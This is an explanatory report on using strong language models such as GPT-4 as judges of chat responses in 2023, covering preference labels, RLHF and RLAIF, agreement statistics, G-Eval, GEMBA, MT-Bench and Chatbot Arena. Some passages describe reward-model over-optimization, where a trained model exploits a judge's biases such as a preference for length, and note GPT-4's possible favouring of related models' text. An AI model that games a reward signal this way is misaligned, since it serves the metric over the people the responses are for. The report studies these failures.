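# Strong language models as judges of chat responses in 2023, and why AI preference labels spread

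## How chat responses were judged before GPT-4, and the question this raises

A language-model judge is a language model that researchers prompt to score a chatbot's response, or to choose the better of two, in place of a human reader. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within months many research groups were using it to rank chat models, while some were using verdicts from language models as training data for new ones. Evidence that a judge ranks models well does not settle whether its verdicts make good training data, because a ranking needs to be right only on average over many prompts, whereas training data shapes the next model's behaviour.

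Until then people had done most of this reading, largely because the automatic alternatives were poor.

### Why open-ended responses are hard to score

A program can mark a multiple-choice test against an answer key, but most of what people ask of a chat model has no key. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted the prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of them, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. One of the paper's illustrative prompts asks for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. Many different stories would be good responses, even if they had hardly a sentence in common.

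The older automatic metrics work around the missing answer key by comparing a response with a reference text, a sample answer that a person wrote in advance. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that the response shares with the reference. ROUGE, which comes from summarization, also measures overlap; one common version looks for the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Measuring overlap is sensible for translation, where two good renderings of a sentence will share much of their wording, but much less sensible for conversation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a speaker suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply declines and asks for something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but they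 share no words, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

The same study compared the metrics with human ratings. Volunteers from a computer science department scored 100 responses from each of two sources, casual Twitter conversations and technical help with the Ubuntu operating system, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study used rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. On the Twitter data, the best version of BLEU reached a correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings and ROUGE reached 0.12. On the Ubuntu data, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings. Ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated with each other at about 0.95. The sample was small, and each conversation had only one reference reply. More references might have helped the metrics, but few datasets had them.

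A second weakness of word overlap is that it can stop being informative as models improve. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found this in summaries of Reddit posts. When both summaries came from models that had only imitated human examples, the one that human labelers preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from a better model, trained on human preferences, the figure fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

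### Preference labels and win rates

The remaining option was to ask people. In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. The recorded choice is called a preference label. In single-answer grading, the rater sees one response and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) notes that scores can miss small differences that a direct comparison would reveal, but that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and fifty make 1,225.

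Comparing two models on many prompts gives a win rate, the share of prompts on which raters prefer one model's response to the other's. If raters prefer model X on 120 of 200 prompts, its win rate is 60%. A win rate means little unless the reader knows which model was the opponent. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions and called them InstructGPT. They report that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt.

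These human labels are slow and expensive to collect. The training set of Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of labeler hours. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues spent $242 on crowd workers for each model they evaluated on 805 instructions. A group developing a model may want such an evaluation every few days.

### Where the labels enter training

Preference labels had a second career as training material, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The procedure has four steps.

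1. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and developers train a pretrained language model to imitate them.
2. The resulting model produces several responses to each of a new set of prompts, and people compare them. The preference labels enter here. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise labels.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these labels. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer.
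4. The chat model answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model of step 1.

InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for the first training step, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the last step. The last set needed no human labels because the reward model scored the responses.

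Step 3 has to turn choices into numbers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual way of doing this, the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses, and $r$ is the reward model's score. If the two scores are equal, the probability that $y_w$ is preferred is 50%. It rises to 73% if $y_w$ leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change the probabilities.

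The formula contains no term for who made the choice. A developer can replace the people in step 2 with a judge and leave the rest of the procedure as it was, and the result is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The judge and the reward model remain different things. The judge is a general language model working from written instructions, while the reward model has learned its scores from labels. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, a method of 2023, uses the same labels without a separate reward model.)

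The fourth step also explains why a judge's errors may do more harm in training than in ranking. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models to pursue a reward model's scores, optimizing some harder than others. Light optimization improved the summaries. Heavy optimization made them worse, until higher scores went with summaries that labelers liked less. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. These flaws arose in a reward model trained on human labels. If the labels came from a judge with consistent biases, the reward model would learn those too, and optimization would exploit them.

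### Measuring whether a judge matches people

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same verdict. A judge's agreement with people has to be compared with how often people agree with one another. The labelers who produced the training data for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another 73% of the time when comparing summaries, even though they had written the criteria themselves. A judge that agreed with people 75% of the time on such a task would be doing about as well as a person.

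Agreement between humans is the natural standard for a judge, but Zheng and colleagues point out that a judge can exceed it by choosing the majority answer each time. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, so their agreement is one third. A judge that picks A agrees with two of the three people and scores two thirds. Such a judge predicts the common opinion well, which is useful, but its higher score does not show that it evaluates responses more carefully than the people do.

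Two raters who pick at random between two responses agree 50% of the time, or 33% if they can also declare a tie and use all three verdicts equally often. Reported agreement also depends heavily on how ties are handled. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, human experts agreed with one another on the first question of each conversation in 63% of cases when ties counted, and in 81% when tied votes were left out. A judge's 80% agreement without ties should therefore not be compared with the human figure of 63% with ties.

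Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance alone would give,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so an agreement of 80% where chance gives 50% yields a kappa of 0.6. The correction matters most when raters have habits. If two raters each choose the first response 90% of the time, whatever it contains, chance alone makes them agree on 82% of comparisons, and an observed 80% gives a kappa of about −0.1. In the dialogue study by Liu and colleagues the median kappa between volunteers was about 0.55.

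Scores from 1 to 10 need a different measure. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). With $n$ ranked things and no ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the gap between a thing's two ranks. If people rank five responses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a judge ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the item-level correlation is 0.8. The formula also works for leaderboards, which rank models by win rate or average score. A judge that swaps the top two of four models also gets 0.8.

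A judge can disagree with people on many individual comparisons and still rank models correctly. Suppose people prefer one model on 60% of prompts, and a judge reverses the human verdict at random 30% of the time. The judge agrees with people on only 70% of comparisons and reports a win rate of 54% instead of 60%, but with enough prompts it will almost always put the right model first. Dubois and colleagues found a similar pattern. A single GPT-4 prompt matched human annotators on 65% of comparisons, yet a pool of simulated annotators, used both to train and to test models, ranked them nearly as the human pipeline did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. However, averaging over many prompts removes only random error. If the judge favours long responses, a long-winded model gains an advantage across the whole test, and adding prompts only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

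### Three explanations for the spread of AI labels

In December 2022, three months before GPT-4's release, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described in *Constitutional AI* an assistant that Anthropic had trained on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. They thought that large models might already be approaching crowd workers at recognizing harmful behaviour. Wider adoption of AI preference labels followed in 2023, and there are at least three possible explanations for this timing.

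According to the threshold explanation, AI labels spread because judges became about as reliable as a human rater. If this is right, adoption should come after judges reach human-level agreement, meaning that they agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, and it should be concentrated among groups that used such judges. Widespread labelling with judges known to be weaker would be evidence against this explanation, as would several adopters never having checked their judge against people.

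The new-idea explanation is that AI preference labels spread because a publication showed that a model could learn from another model's preferences, and others copied the method. If so, adoption should have followed the publication regardless of how strong the judges were, and groups should have used weak judges as well as strong ones. This explanation would not easily account for a long delay in which groups knew of the method and had a usable model but kept using human labels.

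Under the price-and-access explanation, AI preference labels spread because they were cheap and more groups could use them, rather than because the judge was accurate. Human labels cost money and take time, and Dubois and colleagues put the price of their simulated labels at one forty-fifth that of crowd workers. But cheap labels are of little use to a group that has no model to train or cannot manage reinforcement learning. If this explanation is right, adoption should follow cheap interfaces to strong models, open base models that anyone can train further, and simpler training methods such as DPO. Groups without the budget for human labelers should adopt AI labels first, and they should accept a judge that is somewhat worse than a person if it is much cheaper.

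Dates alone cannot distinguish these explanations, since GPT-4, open base models and simpler training methods all arrived within the same year. More than one explanation can also be true. A judge may need to be reliable enough before its price matters, and that threshold may be well below the reliability of a human rater. The most informative cases are those in which the causes did not occur together, as when a group used a weak judge because it was cheap, or had a strong judge but kept paying people.

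## Tests against existing human ratings: G-Eval and the other studies of early 2023

Most of the first studies of language-model judges used existing human ratings. Researchers in summarization and translation had spent years collecting these ratings to test metrics such as ROUGE, and anyone could reuse them. In early 2023 several groups each had a language model rate the texts in such a dataset and calculated how closely its ratings corresponded to the human ones. In *GPTScore*, Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023) call this procedure meta-evaluation because it evaluates the evaluator rather than the text.

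Several of these studies use SummEval, a dataset of news article summaries by 16 summarization systems, with human ratings for coherence, consistency with the facts of the article, fluency and relevance. For each article, the researcher ranks the 16 summaries by their human ratings and again by the model's ratings, then calculates the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The average over all articles is called the sample-level correlation. It only compares summaries of the same article, so a judge can't raise its correlation by detecting which articles are harder to summarize.

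Some of the studies also report Kendall's tau, which is computed from pairs of texts. Without ties, it is the share of pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The rankings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 have a Spearman correlation of 0.8, but they agree on eight of the ten pairs, so their tau is 0.6. A tau of 0.4 is therefore a better result than a Spearman correlation of 0.4.

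### From a prompt to a score

There are two ways to get a rating out of a language model. Fu and colleagues never ask for one. Their prompt tells the model to write, for example, a fluent and grammatical summary of an article, and they then calculate how probable the model finds the summary that they want to evaluate:

$$\text{GPTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p(h_t \mid h_{<t}, T)$$

Here $h_t$ is the summary's $t$-th token (a word or part of a word), $h_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $T$ is the prompt, including the article. The weights $w_t$ are all equal. To evaluate a different quality, the researcher only has to rewrite the instruction. Fu and colleagues tried this with 19 models on 37 datasets, covering 22 qualities from fluency to likeability.

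The method's weakness is that a text's probability may not match its quality. On whole dialogues, scores from OpenAI's text-davinci-001 had an average Spearman correlation of 0.54 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.14 for text-davinci-003, a model of the same size that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. The newer model did better than the older one on summaries, and Fu and colleagues leave open the reason for the difference.

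The other way is to ask the model for a rating in words. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), first posted on 29 March 2023, does this with GPT-4 in four steps.

1. The researcher writes a task description and a criterion. For coherence, the prompt explains that the model will rate a summary of a news article from 1 to 5, and that a coherent summary builds from sentence to sentence instead of heaping up related information.
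2. The researcher adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and lets the model continue. For coherence, the model wrote three steps: find the article's main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. These steps become part of the prompt.
3. The researcher adds the article, the summary and a short form that ends in "Coherence:", and the model fills in the number.
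4. The final score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each.

With $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the possible ratings and $p(s_i)$ for their probabilities, the score in step 4 is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

Suppose the model rates a summary from 1 to 5, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.05 for the five ratings. The weighted score is 0.05 + 0.20 + 1.35 + 1.40 + 0.25 = 3.25. For a second summary, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, and the score is 2.70. The most likely rating is 3 in both cases, so using only that rating would score the summaries equally. Liu and colleagues introduced the weighting because models nearly always answered in whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, and often gave most texts the same rating.

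OpenAI did not let users see GPT-4's token probabilities, so Liu and colleagues asked for each rating 20 times, at a setting where the model picks its answer at random according to those probabilities, and used the frequencies as estimates. If GPT-4 answers 2 twice, 3 eleven times and 4 seven times, the average is again 3.25. With the probabilities of the first summary above, an average of 20 answers would typically miss the true score by about 0.2 points. That is accurate enough to tell apart the two summaries in the example, but not two that are nearly equal.

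### How much the prompting added

On SummEval, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings. The best earlier metric was UniEval, a much smaller model trained specifically to evaluate text, which reached 0.474. GPTScore reached 0.417, and the versions of ROUGE reached between 0.165 and 0.205.

Liu and colleagues then removed parts of their method one at a time. G-Eval's published averages do not equal the means of the four correlations printed beside them, although UniEval's and GPTScore's do, so the table below gives both the published averages and the means.

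| Version of G-Eval with GPT-4 | Published average | Mean of the four qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| Without the model's own evaluation steps | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| Without probability weighting | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| Bare request for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

In either column, the self-written steps and the weighting each added less than 0.02. The bare request, which left out the task description and criteria as well as the steps, caused a larger drop of between 0.035 and 0.07. Telling GPT-4 what coherence means seems to have mattered more than the method's two new techniques. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 had a larger effect than any of these changes, lowering the published average to 0.401.

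A simple prompt to GPT-4 did about as well as UniEval, the strongest trained evaluator of the time, which may help explain why judges spread. A group could get a usable judge with access to the model and a clear description of what it was looking for, without mastering a special method.

G-Eval also did well on Topical-Chat, a set of dialogue replies that people had rated for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and use of a supplied fact. Its average Spearman correlation with those ratings was 0.588, against 0.417 for UniEval. Topical-Chat is the closest to chat of the paper's three benchmarks, but each reply is a single turn in a conversation about an interesting fact, and no user is asking for help with a task.

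### Ranking systems and rating single texts

Translation provided the clearest case of a judge that ranked systems well but was mediocre on individual texts. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) tested a method called GEMBA on data from WMT22, the 2022 round of an annual machine translation competition. Professional annotators had marked the errors in about 106,000 segments translated from English into German and Russian and from Chinese into English. With its main prompt, GEMBA has a GPT model score each segment from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar), and a translation system's score is the average over all its segments.

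For every pair of systems, Kocmi and Federmann checked whether GEMBA ranked the two in the same order as the annotators. With GPT-4 and a human reference translation in the prompt, it agreed with the annotators on 89.8% of pairs, compared with 85.0% for the best metric from the competition and 70.8% for BLEU. Without the reference translation, GPT-4 still reached 87.6%. Two other prompt versions, which asked for stars or for one of five quality labels, reached 91.2%, though choosing the best of eight versions after seeing the results inflates the score.

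On single segments the advantage disappeared. GPT-4's tau with the annotators was 0.36 to 0.38 across the three language pairs, compared with 0.36 to 0.43 for the competition's best metric. One likely reason is that GPT-4 used few distinct scores. It gave exactly 95 to more than half of all segments, and to about 60% when it saw no reference, so its scores often did not show which of two translations was better. The averages still separated the systems because better systems received high scores more often.

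The segment-level result is more relevant for preference labels than for leaderboards, and at that level GPT-4 was no better than existing metrics. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) also found limits on single translations when it used GEMBA to pick out English translations of Pali texts for human review. With a strong model, GEMBA was the best reference-free signal tested, but the tenth of translations it marked as riskiest contained only 47.3% of the major errors the author had labelled.

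In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) found a similar gap using new ratings instead of existing ones. Three certified English teachers read 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and rated each from 1 to 5 for grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance to the writing prompt. Four language models received the same instructions and questions. Chiang and Lee chose stories because earlier research had found that English teachers clearly preferred human stories to GPT-2's, while crowd workers could not tell them apart.

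The two strongest models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, shared the teachers' preference on all four qualities, but its size varied a good deal, for example in the likability ratings.

| Rater | Human-written stories | GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|
| English teachers | 3.78 | 2.59 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.99 | 3.84 |
| ChatGPT | 2.44 | 1.59 |

Text-davinci-003's ratings showed a gap in the same direction as the teachers', but about an eighth as large. Its ratings of individual stories only loosely matched theirs. Tau ranged from 0.12 for the grammar of GPT-2's stories to 0.43 for their relevance. Ignoring ties, this means that the model and the teachers put 56% to 72% of story pairs in the same order. Some of the disagreement comes from the teachers, who also agreed only weakly with one another about grammar.

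Chiang and Lee ran a second test on news titles in which three programs had replaced words with synonyms to fool a text classifier. Such replacements often produce unnatural sentences. ChatGPT rated the altered titles well below the originals, as the teachers did, and agreed with them about which program did the least damage. But it rated the altered titles higher than the teachers did, giving those from the best program 3.71 for fluency, compared with the teachers' 3.01.

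The paper also compared cost and time. One teacher charged $140 to rate 200 stories, and the human ratings took over a week to collect, including recruitment. Text-davinci-003 took a few hours and cost less than $5. Chiang and Lee recommended language models for quick checks during development and human raters before a system goes into use. They did not propose using the ratings as training labels.

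They submitted the paper on 13 January 2023, two months before GPT-4's release, and say that they knew of no earlier work on the idea. Kocmi and Federmann, who had their first results in early February, also believed that they were the first. The two groups seem to have started using language models for evaluation independently, within weeks of each other and shortly after ChatGPT became available. Access to capable models would explain this better than everybody copying a single publication. This evidence only concerns judges used for evaluation, though, and the idea of training on AI labels has a separate history.

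### The human ratings behind a correlation

A correlation also depends on how people produced their ratings. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023) encountered this in *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?*, which tested ChatGPT on five existing natural language generation (NLG) datasets. They ran the experiments through ChatGPT's website in February and March 2023 because OpenAI offered no programming interface to it at the time. They asked for a score from 0 to 100 or for one to five stars, with or without a human reference text in the prompt.

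ChatGPT did best on short stories, where its correlation with human ratings was 0.507. Perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, came second at 0.324, and ROUGE was close to zero. On SummEval, ChatGPT reached 0.425, higher than the older metrics in the comparison. On NewsRoom, another set of news summaries, it reached 0.504 but scored lower than BARTScore, which uses a much smaller language model and reached 0.650.

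On the fifth dataset, RealSumm, the result reversed. With one version of the prompt, ChatGPT's scores had a correlation of 0.195 with the human scores, while ROUGE's had 0.498. Wang and colleagues trace this to the annotation method. RealSumm's annotators listed the pieces of information in a human reference summary and counted how many of them each system's summary contained. ROUGE measures overlap with a reference summary, so it has an advantage at predicting that count. ChatGPT's low correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether it recognizes a good summary. By the same reasoning, a high correlation on another dataset may partly reflect a match between the prompt and the annotators' instructions.

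The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When Wang and colleagues added a reference story to the 0-to-100 prompt, the correlation with human ratings of stories fell from 0.507 to 0.411.

### What the correlations leave open about chat

Nearly all the texts in these tests were summaries, translations, short stories or descriptions generated from data. The raters, human and machine, mostly scored one text at a time on a named quality such as fluency. A chat response, by contrast, may have to explain a legal term or fix a program, and its reader wants to know whether it is helpful overall. Liu and colleagues note that free-form instructions may call for criteria that adapt to what each user wants, and they leave the use of G-Eval on such tasks to further research.

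The rated systems were also weaker than those developers wanted to compare in 2023. Wang and colleagues point out that their datasets predate the era of large language models. Telling a garbled summary from a competent one is easier than choosing between two fluent responses that differ in accuracy or tone.

Another risk with public datasets is that a model may have seen the human ratings during training. Kocmi and Federmann could largely rule this out, because the WMT22 organizers released the test data in December 2022 and OpenAI stated that its training data ended in September 2021. The same argument is weaker for G-Eval because SummEval dates from 2021 or earlier.

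Even at face value, 0.514 is a moderate correlation. G-Eval's tau on SummEval was 0.418, which without ties would mean that GPT-4 and the human ratings put 71% of pairs in the same order. That is close to the 73% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's labelers, but the similarity means little because the labelers were comparing different texts under different instructions. A fair comparison would need the correlation between one human rater and the others on the same summaries. G-Eval instead compares GPT-4 with other automatic metrics. Its results show that GPT-4 was the best automatic evaluator of its time on this benchmark, but the threshold explanation requires a stronger claim.

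### G-Eval's warning about model-written text

Liu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 favoured text by a related model. They used news articles that each had one summary by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, which annotators had compared. They grouped the articles by whether the annotators had preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's or called them equal, and had GPT-4 score all the summaries.

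GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score than the human summaries in all three groups, including the one in which people had preferred the human summaries. The differences were small, a fraction of a point on the five-point scale.

The paper gives two possible reasons. One is that the summaries were hard to compare. The annotators barely agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance. The other is that GPT-4 may judge summaries by the same criteria GPT-3.5 uses to write them, and so score GPT-3.5's summaries higher.

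The low agreement weakens the result, because the group of articles where people preferred the human summary may largely reflect chance. But random disagreement among people cannot by itself explain why GPT-4 favored GPT-3.5's summaries in every group. Either GPT-4 was biased, or GPT-3.5's summaries were slightly better in some respect that the annotators did not consistently reward, and this experiment cannot show which. Liu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and later studies tested self-preference more directly.

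G-Eval expresses more concern about using language model judges in training than in evaluation. It warns that if developers used a judge's scores as a reward, the model being trained could adapt to the judge's criteria at the expense of what human readers value. A judge that shared those criteria would not detect the error.

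## Agreement with experts and website visitors: MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

The studies of existing ratings did not establish how well GPT-4 could judge chat responses, but developers started using it for that almost immediately. LMSYS, a group of students and professors from UC Berkeley and several other universities, published *Vicuna* (2023) as a blog post on 30 March. The group used GPT-4 to score its new chatbot, Vicuna-13B, against four others, but did not compare the scores with human ratings. Vicuna-13B cost about $300 to train. It started from Meta's language model LLaMA and learned from some 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.

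### The Vicuna evaluation

The Vicuna team had GPT-4 write ten questions in each of eight categories, including roleplay, coding and Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. GPT-4 also scored the responses. For each question, the team showed it Vicuna's response together with another chatbot's, and it scored both out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The highest possible total over the 80 questions was 800.

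| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The claim in the post's title that Vicuna has 90% of ChatGPT's quality is based on GPT-4's total scores, 638 for Vicuna and 693 for ChatGPT, a ratio of 92%. But the totals do not measure quality on a fixed scale. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca instead, it gave Vicuna 704 points, 0.8 more per response, although Vicuna's responses were apparently the same. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and math.

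LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), posted on 22 June, reports that using GPT-4 as a judge had become popular and that several other groups had adopted the method. So at least some researchers were using GPT-4 to evaluate chatbots before LMSYS had checked its verdicts against people's. They may have read the verdicts and found them sensible, but they did not wait for proof of human-level agreement. They were also using GPT-4 to compare models, not to label training data.

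### Two sources of human votes

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues (the Vicuna team plus one new member) checked whether model judges agreed with people. They collected votes from paid raters on a fixed set of questions, MT-Bench, and from visitors to a public website, Chatbot Arena.

MT-Bench has 80 questions that the team wrote by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science and the humanities. Each question has two turns. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Another gives the function $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$, asks for $f(2)$, and then asks which $x$ makes the function zero. (The answer to the first part is 0, so a model that gets it right already has one solution to the second.)

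Six models answered all the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The paper describes its 58 raters, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, as experts. Each judged at least 20 questions and earned $20 per 20 questions, or around $35 an hour. Raters saw two anonymous models' responses to the first turn, voted for the better one or a tie, and then did the same for the second turn. Their instructions closely followed the prompt GPT-4 received as a judge, but added a request to use the tie button sparingly. Raters could skip up to five questions, and for some math and reasoning questions they could look at a reference solution. They cast about 3,000 votes.

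Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who are neither paid nor selected, ask two anonymous models anything they like and vote for the better response. The site then names the models. After a month it had about 30,000 votes, from which Zheng and colleagues sampled 3,000 on single-turn conversations. The votes came from 2,114 internet addresses and covered nine models, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B and Dolly-12B.

The MT-Bench raters were careful, but they judged responses to questions that other people had written. Arena visitors judged responses to their own questions and knew what they wanted, but they may have voted hastily. Both sets of judgments mainly concern helpfulness. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they largely neglected safety, so their results don't show whether the harmlessness labels that Bai and colleagues had used at Anthropic were reliable.

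### How GPT-4 gave its verdicts

GPT-4 compared pairs of responses under instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the responses. It had to write a short explanation before choosing A, B or a tie. For the second turn, the prompt included both complete conversations. When the team had split the conversations into separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes failed to identify which earlier response a follow-up question referred to.

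In single-answer grading, GPT-4 explained its opinion before giving a score from 1 to 10. Two scores can be converted into a pairwise verdict, where the response with the higher score wins and equal scores are a tie.

GPT-4 tended to favour whichever response came first, so Zheng and colleagues had it judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. A response won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times. If GPT-4 chose a different response each time, they recorded a tie. A tie can therefore mean either that GPT-4 found the responses equal or that it contradicted itself. When GPT-4 contradicted itself on a pair that a human had judged a tie, they counted the two verdicts as agreeing.

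### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

The table shows how often both sides gave the same verdict, first across all comparisons and then across only those in which both picked a winner.

| Votes | Raters compared | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | GPT-4 (pairwise) and a human | 66% | 85% |
| | GPT-4 (single-answer) and a human | 60% | 85% |
| | Two humans | 63% | 81% |
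| MT-Bench, second turn | GPT-4 (pairwise) and a human | 66% | 85% |
| | GPT-4 (single-answer) and a human | 59% | 84% |
| | Two humans | 67% | 82% |
| Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 (pairwise) and a visitor | 64% | 87% |
| | GPT-4 (single-answer) and a visitor | 60% | 85% |

On the first turn, pairwise GPT-4 agreed with the raters slightly more often than they agreed with one another. The difference is small for the size of the sample. Even if every vote were independent, its margin of error would be about four percentage points, with or without ties. On the second turn, with ties included, agreement between raters was one percentage point higher than agreement between GPT-4 and the raters. These results suggest that GPT-4 agreed with the raters about as often as they agreed with each other, but not that it did better.

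Zheng and colleagues go a little further and take the 85% as a sign that GPT-4's verdicts align closely with the majority of humans, but their direct test of this is weak. GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote on 67% of first-turn comparisons with ties and 85% without, practically the same as its agreement with individual raters. This may be because the comparisons had few votes, with 1,343 votes for 821 comparisons, or about 1.6 each. When a comparison has only one or two votes, agreement with the majority equals average agreement with the individual raters, because the calculation counts an even split as half. Only comparisons with at least three votes could have shown a difference, and they made up at most a third of the total.

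Chatbot Arena has no figure for agreement between humans, because only one person voted on each conversation. GPT-4's 87% agreement with visitors is the highest number in the table, but we can't tell whether a second visitor would have agreed with the first more or less often than GPT-4 did.

### What "over 80%" leaves out

The paper's abstract reports over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and humans, "the same level of agreement between humans". This figure excludes every comparison in which either side declared a tie or GPT-4 contradicted itself. On Chatbot Arena, that leaves 1,944 of 3,066 comparisons, or 63%.

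GPT-4 agreed with the visitor on 64% of all 3,066 Arena comparisons, or about 1,962. Among the 1,944 where both picked a winner, it agreed on 87%, or about 1,691. The remaining agreements, about 271, must be comparisons that both called a tie.

| Outcome on Chatbot Arena | Comparisons (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose the same winner | 1,691 | 55% |
| They chose opposite winners | 253 | 8% |
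| Both gave a tie | 271 | 9% |
| One chose a winner, the other gave a tie | 851 | 28% |

GPT-4 rarely picked the response that a visitor had voted against. But in the 1,122 comparisons where GPT-4, the visitor or both chose no winner, they agreed only about a quarter of the time. They often disagreed about which responses were too close to call, or GPT-4 contradicted itself, which counted as a tie, when the visitor had picked a winner.

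The exclusion also raises the agreement expected by chance from 33% to 50%. Corrected for this with the formula for Cohen's kappa, the two Arena figures become

$$\frac{0.64 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.46 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.87 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.74$$

For the first turn of MT-Bench, the same calculation gives GPT-4 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without, while pairs of humans get 0.45 and 0.62. These figures are approximate, because a true kappa uses the rates at which the raters actually gave each verdict. The correction does not change the comparison between GPT-4 and people, but it does show that only part of the gap between 64% and 87% comes from having fewer possible verdicts. The rest comes from dropping harder cases.

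Leaving out ties does little harm when ranking models, since a tie favours neither model, but it causes more trouble when the judge's verdicts are used as training data. A developer who runs the judge in both orders can discard the pairs where its verdict changes with the order, but not the pairs that a person would have called a tie, because no person has looked at them. A developer who runs the judge only once per pair to save money can't identify the inconsistent pairs either, and the 85% or 87% agreement no longer describes the resulting labels.

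### Close pairs and unequal pairs

How often a judge agrees with people also depends on which models wrote the responses. Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each pair of models, leaving out ties. Agreement rose from 70% when the two models had similar win rates to nearly 100% when one was far better.

Some of the model pairs were very unequal. Of the 15 possible pairs, nine set one of the three commercial models against one of the three open ones, and five included LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant. In one comparison, a user asks for three examples of how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. LLaMA's third example is "Increasing the money supply and lowering the discount rate and increasing the money supply." Vicuna discusses interest rates, inflation and jobs. Almost any reader would prefer Vicuna's response, as GPT-4 did.

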